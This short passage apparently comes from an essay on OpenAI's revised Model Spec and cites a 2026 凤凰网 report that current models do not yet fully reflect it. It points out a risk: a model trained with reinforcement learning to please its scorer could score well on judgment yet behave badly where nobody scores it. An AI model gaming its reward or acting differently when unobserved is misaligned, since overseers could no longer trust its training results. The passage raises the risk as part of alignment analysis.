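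A well-written Spec also has to influence behaviour. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring other training methods, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If those methods use reinforcement learning, a person or program will have to score the model's judgment. A model that has learned to do whatever the scorer favours could then score well on judgment in training and still behave badly where nobody is scoring it.
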